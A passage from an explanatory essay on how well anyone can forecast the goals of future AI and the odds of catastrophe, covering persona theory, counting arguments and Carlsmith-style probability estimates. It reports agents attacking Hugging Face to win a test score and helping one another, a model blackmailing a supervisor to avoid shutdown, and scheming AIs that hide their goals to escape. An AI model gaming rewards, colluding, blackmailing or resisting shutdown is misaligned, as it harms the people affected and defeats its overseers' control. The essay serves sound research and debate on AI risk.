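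Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their tests, in which the answer that earned a good score was also the answer people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more accurately, and bias would then make up most of the error. The researchers conclude that research on badly chosen rewards becomes relatively more important. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents pursued a good score over an honest solution, supports this conclusion.

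It is hard to say which pattern would dominate in a superintelligence. Questions that are hard for present models would be easy for it, and larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Incoherence would therefore give us little protection if taking over the world were easy for it. If a takeover were near the limit of its abilities, it might fail through an erratic mistake, perhaps after doing great damage.

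### Characters from training text

When the agents that later attacked Hugging Face discovered one another, some reacted with great excitement, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" Such a reaction has no obvious use to an optimiser. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that behaviour like this comes from the characters a language model learns to simulate. In its initial training, the model learns to predict text by real people and about fictional characters, and so learns to simulate them all. Later training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. On this view, people who talk to an AI assistant are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

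The idea builds on the simulator and role-play accounts of language models, but adds a specific role for later training. *The persona selection model*, in a version written for an online forum, compares a language model to an actor or author and notes that assistants often appear frustrated by difficult tasks, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Anthropic's shorter version, which has the same title, describes how Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Developers had no reason to train Claude to say this, but a human colleague might say something like it.

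On this view, we should expect an assistant to have something like a human personality, with traits that go together as they do in people. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about AI assistants partly as we do about people. They also suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text, to give the model better characters to draw on.

The persona view plausibly explains the blackmail experiment. Fiction contains many AIs that fight to stay switched on, and a scenario with an AI facing shutdown and a guilty supervisor may have led the model to play one. But a real blackmail threat would do the same damage wherever the model got the idea.

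The persona view also explains why the agents in the Hugging Face attack helped one another even when this left them worse off, which is puzzling if each was pursuing only its own score. They behaved rather like members of a hacking club. But human writing contains so many characters that we can find one to fit almost any behaviour afterwards. A better test would be to predict the side effects of training in advance. For example, if the persona view is right, a model trained to cheat at games should also acquire other traits of people who cheat.

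Even if the persona view is right about today's assistants, the character might matter less as developers train models harder for results. The model playing the character could also have aims that the character doesn't share. The agents' behaviour towards Hugging Face could have come from a human-like character that had learned to care too much about passing tests, or from training that had worn away part of a more decent character. We can't tell which from their written reasoning alone.

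In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects two opposing views. One is that AI is safe because it will simply do what people train it to do. The other is that a powerful AI must end up seeking power because power helps with any goal. He thinks the second view wrongly assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, when real models have picked up a variety of human-like motives and characters. But he thinks such models could still be dangerous. A model might copy the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or take a moral idea to a terrible conclusion, without reasoning that it needed power.

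The evidence from current systems fits Amodei's position better than either of the views he rejects. Most models behave well most of the time, and when they don't, their motives are usually mixed or unclear. But this evidence also fits many other forecasts, and Amodei's company sells the models. His position also assumes that human-like motives will keep influencing models' behaviour as they become more capable. In the attack on Hugging Face, those motives were easy to see in how the agents treated one another, but they did little to protect Hugging Face.

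## How much confidence does any forecast of AI goals deserve?

The behaviour of today's models fits many different forecasts about superintelligence, so some people start from the range of possible minds instead. They argue that if few possible goals are good for us, an AI will probably end up with one of the others. Other forecasters divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask AI researchers what they expect. The estimates range from less than one in a thousand to near certainty, though they aren't all probabilities of the same thing.

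### Counting the possible goals

The argument from the number of possible goals is known as the counting argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival.
3. We have no good reason to think that training strongly favours that fraction.
4. So the AI will probably have a goal that isn't compatible with human survival.

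The last step relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that this works well for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Nobody has designed AI training to pick each goal equally often.

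The principle of indifference also gives different answers from the same evidence, depending on how we group the possibilities. Suppose we know only that an AI wants to help people, make paperclips or calculate pi. If we treat these as three equally likely possibilities, the chance that it wants to help is 1/3. If we group them as "wants to help" and "wants something else", the chance is 1/2. If paperclips come in 98 colours and we count each colour as a separate goal, there are 100 possibilities and the chance is 1/100.

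A single correct way to list the possibilities would help, but there may not be one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about a circle, to show why. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. If you draw a random straight line across the circle from edge to edge, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

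- Suppose we pick two random points on the edge and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The line is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the third of the edge between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- Suppose we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles. The line is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
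- Suppose we pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the middle of the line. The line is longer if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

"A random line" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to draw it, and the same is true of "a random superintelligence" until somebody specifies how to make one. The permutation counts in the power-seeking theorems have the same weakness.

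### What training does to the count

Belrose and Pope mainly address a counting argument about scheming. A scheming AI pretends to share people's goals while planning to escape, gain power and pursue its own. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training without scheming. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will supposedly tend to produce one.

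Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer them all is

19,999^100,000,000

The researchers gave the network only 992 questions to learn from. Such networks learn to answer questions they haven't seen. Someone who simply counted the ways of getting those 992 right would expect the network to fail on new questions, because nearly all of those ways get almost all the other questions wrong.

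In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that fail in the predicted way, scoring almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training started among many such networks but ended at a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. So training doesn't produce a random pick from all the networks that fit its examples.

One reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of rules. There is only one correct rule for addition, but many programs follow it. A short program leaves more room for extra code that makes no difference, so simple rules have more programs than complicated ones. If we count programs, we should expect the network to learn to add. Commenters on their article argued that a corrected count could still favour bad goals, because an AI's simplest possible goal might be something like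 making everything black.

Another commenter thought that learning a goal differs from learning to add. A network that has only memorised example sums fails when given new ones. But an AI that understood it was in training could give the right answers whatever its goal, because doing so would help it pursue that goal later. Good performance would then be weak evidence of what its goal was.

This reply assumes that the AI can already deceive people when it acquires its goal. Simpler systems are easier to correct. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to collect it. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games,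 but the agent learned none of them. This is good evidence that a small change in training can matter more than the number of wrong rules that fit the training games, at least for an agent too simple to hide its goal.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI's goal is a separate part that training could fill with anything. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for operations and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. If it searches through enough plans, it may tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be choosing plans that confuse its risk predictor, not pursuing a world without lawsuits. So they think we should predict an AI's goals from the behaviour it learns in training. Their example shows that an internal score need not become a far-reaching ambition, but it doesn't rule out an AI that represents a goal and plans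 for it, as people often do.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that most of the possible DNA sequences for something cleverer than a mouse would probably produce a legless blob of brain. Clever animals usually have legs anyway, because evolution favours legs. We don't know how hard it is to design training that favours leaving humans alive as reliably as evolution favours legs.

One of that author's critics still starts with a counting argument. He puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999, a figure he says he made up for illustration. He then raises it to about 20 per cent for a network that has learned from human text, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. Even his estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his judgement of what training does. That judgement may be pessimistic, since developers can reward the wrong thing,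 as they seem to have done with the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried a different method in 2021. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* describes how he divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

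| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
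| This grows until humanity is completely disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5 per cent, leaves out anything that happens after 2070 and disasters that people cause by misusing AI, so it is not the probability that AI causes serious harm.

Only the third and fourth steps are mainly about AI goals. Together they have a probability of 0.4 × 0.65 = 26 per cent if the first two hold. The fifth is about whether the AIs would win, and Carlsmith gave it only 40 per cent, partly because people might learn from earlier, smaller failures, recall products and pass new laws in time.

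By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The original table also gives about 10 per cent if we treat the first two steps as certain. Those steps look more likely than they did in 2021 because companies now sell agents that plan and act on their own, though these agents may not be as powerful as the ones he had in mind.

### Too many steps, or too few?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought this figure much too low. His own estimate used three broad steps, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

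Some critics think that splitting a forecast into many steps pushes the estimate down. Suppose a cautious forecaster divides an event into ten steps and gives none of them a probability above 80 per cent. His estimate for the event can't exceed 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even if the event is almost certain. His caution about each step makes him overconfident that the event won't happen.

A forecaster may also forget that the steps affect one another. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 50 per cent, not 25. Carlsmith avoided this mistake in principle by assuming at each step that the earlier ones had happened, but it's hard to imagine a world in which three unlikely things have already happened and judge what would come next.

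*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticises Carlsmith's choice to ask how we might get into a catastrophe, when we could ask how we would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Surviving until 2070 wouldn't be enough if the danger continued. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent in every decade (an invented figure), the chance of disaster within fifty years would be 41 per cent.

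*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the same disagreement in terms of logic. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires several things all to happen, whereas in Soares's any one of several is enough. If there are three independent ways to fail, each with a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The two ways of dividing up the problem should give the same answer if we estimate consistently, but people rarely do.

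When a forecast tells a single story, the steps it depends on are easy to overlook. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neither lay out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that evidence could refute. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* lists some of the steps such a story needs: the AI has goals, they differ from ours, it hides them during training, it pursues them after release, and the result is bad for us. If each step has a 90 per cent chance given the earlier ones, all five have a 59 per cent chance of happening. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole story, we would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each step.

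Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these steps support one another, because a sufficiently capable AI with goals its developers would reject has an obvious reason to hide them. That would justify a high probability for the third step once we accept the first two, but not for the second step, which is the one that most needs evidence about training.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start with survival and ask how it could fail. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper "AI survival stories", describes the four stories they consider:

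- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- *Oversight*: some AIs do have such goals, but we can reliably detect them and switch them off.

AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Optimists can therefore rely on several stories together without being sure of any of them. But the stories may fail for the same reason. Companies in a hurry might do both alignment and oversight badly, so an optimist can't assume that oversight is just as likely to work after alignment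 has failed.

Cappelen and his colleagues look ahead a few thousand years. They also count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people survive but lose control of their own future. Their question is therefore broader than Carlsmith's. A ban on powerful AI until 2070 would avoid his catastrophe, but might postpone theirs by only a few decades.

Svarc defends the alignment story. Cappelen and his colleagues argue that AI workers will have long-term goals that favour some people over others, which will bring the AIs into conflict with humans. Svarc points out that countries also have such goals and fight, but to show that they will destroy humanity we would need to explain how, perhaps by describing their nuclear weapons and the leaders who might use them. The comparison shows that conflict alone doesn't imply destruction, but it is less reassuring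 about AI, because a country needs living people and a superintelligence might not.

Svarc also examines the evidence that current methods of alignment fail. In one example, a language model meant to do sums added an unnecessary question before its answer. The researchers who collected such examples had designed many of them to show the problem, and warned that the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. Svarc accepts that more worrying examples exist. His criticism doesn't rule out the alignment story or establish how likely it is.

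### What are the numbers probabilities of?

Surveys don't require choosing a single model, but their results depend on the question. In 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, about a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He said the median view was "something like a 10% chance" that AI would kill us all if we kept building it. A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. Five people who answered 0, 1, 10, 60 and 95 per cent would have the same median as five who all answered 10.

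Scher's wording refers to everyone dying, but AI Impacts has also asked about outcomes that people might survive. In its 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other researchers in the survey estimated the chance that AI would cause this *because humans were unable to control it*, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Although the two groups were different, the gap is a good reason not to give much weight to a few percentage points.

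AI researchers also aren't necessarily good at forecasting what AI will do to society. Bales and colleagues note that past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive suggest that the field is especially hard to forecast. They find little consensus about how likely a catastrophe is. These are some of the estimates:

| Source | Estimate | Probability of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5% in 2021, over 10% by 2022 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 |
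| Soares | About 77% | The same |
| AI researchers, according to Scher | About 10% (median) | AI kills everyone if people keep building it |
| Byrnes, on less pessimistic people who worry about AI | 5–50% | Humans go extinct because of AI if progress continues |
| Byrnes, on his own group | Well over 50% | The same |
| Belrose and Pope | Perhaps 0.1% or less | Future AIs begin scheming without anyone intending it |

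Belrose and Pope's figure doesn't directly contradict the median researcher's, because AI could kill people without scheming, for example if a military built it to kill. We also can't compare Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction directly with the others, because it assumes that AIs have already taken over. Multiplying it by the 5.4 per cent chance of disempowerment in Carlsmith's table would give a chance of extinction of just over 1 per cent.

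Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is also at the sceptical end, though the interview with Scher appeared without a number from him. He thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because he expects AI to decide what information reaches us.

### Does ignorance favour either side?

Not knowing which goals an AI will have doesn't justify giving kind and unkind goals equal chances. Doing so would be another use of the principle of indifference, and would fail for the same reason. *Counting arguments in AI safety* doesn't recommend it, and is sceptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who claims to predict the motives of future AIs with certainty.

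One of his readers thought that ignorance did favour the pessimists. We may not know the right way to list the possible goals, but friendly goals would make up a tiny share of nearly every list, unless somebody had chosen the list to favour them. The author replied that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments". To say that *most* lists are bad for us, we would have to count the lists, and we have no agreed way to do that either.

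The reader then offered an imaginary bet. You win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, and pay one cent if it does. Almost anyone would accept, which suggests they put the chance of survival above about one in a hundred billion. So even people who refuse to name a probability seem to have a rough idea of it.

That is true, but a rough idea of the risk can leave a wide range. Someone might accept bets that are good value at any risk between 5 and 60 per cent, and turn down bets whose value depends on where in that range the risk lies. They would have no exact forecast, but would still disagree with anyone who put the risk at 0.1 or 99 per cent. The author says he might bet somewhat like this, though he isn't sure he should.

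To justify either of those figures, we need evidence about the AIs people will build. Belrose and Pope give good reasons to reject a simple count, but rejecting it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Their figure of 0.1 per cent also depends on their claims about training, such as that it favours networks whose behaviour changes little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer, by contrast, would have to change its behaviour sharply once it noticed that it could escape. This is reasonable, but it seems too general to support such a low number.

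Pessimists who are nearly certain have the same difficulty. Byrnes argues that superintelligence will require a particular kind of AI, so he doesn't rely on counting possible minds. But his confidence depends on whether he is right about how people will build it and how that method affects its goals.

### How likely must a disaster be?

We don't need to expect a disaster to take precautions against it. Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. A safety measure that lowered this to 4 per cent would reduce the expected number of deaths from 400 million to 320 million. For this reason, many people who think catastrophe is unlikely still want to study and reduce the risk. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, not to prove that it will happen.

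In the *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith makes a broader case for caution by comparing AI development to building a second advanced species that might be much more powerful than us and that we may be unable to control. We could think building one is reckless without agreeing on any of the numbers in his table.

Thorstad replies that strong claims need equally strong arguments, which he thinks defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit haven't provided. Concern about AI has already led to an international summit and large donations, and further attention to it may leave less for poverty, global health or climate change. The calculation above assumed that the safety measure would lower the risk by one percentage point. If the argument for that figure is weak, the estimate of 80 million lives is also poorly supported.

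A substantial chance that one powerful AI will seek catastrophic amounts of power could be enough to justify precaution. The case doesn't need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of AIs would *probably* do so. But we would still need a reason to think the chance is substantial, and how large it must be depends on what we would give up by taking the precaution.

Suppose 100 million people would die because a permanent ban on superintelligence kept us from getting the medicines it might have discovered. The ban is worth it only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 100 million / 8 billion, or 1.25 percentage points. If careful testing before release would delay those medicines and lead to one million deaths, the testing would need to lower the risk by only 0.0125 percentage points.

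If testing would remove a fifth of the risk, it is worthwhile whether someone estimates that risk at 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but a ban that would remove all the risk is worthwhile only at the higher estimate.
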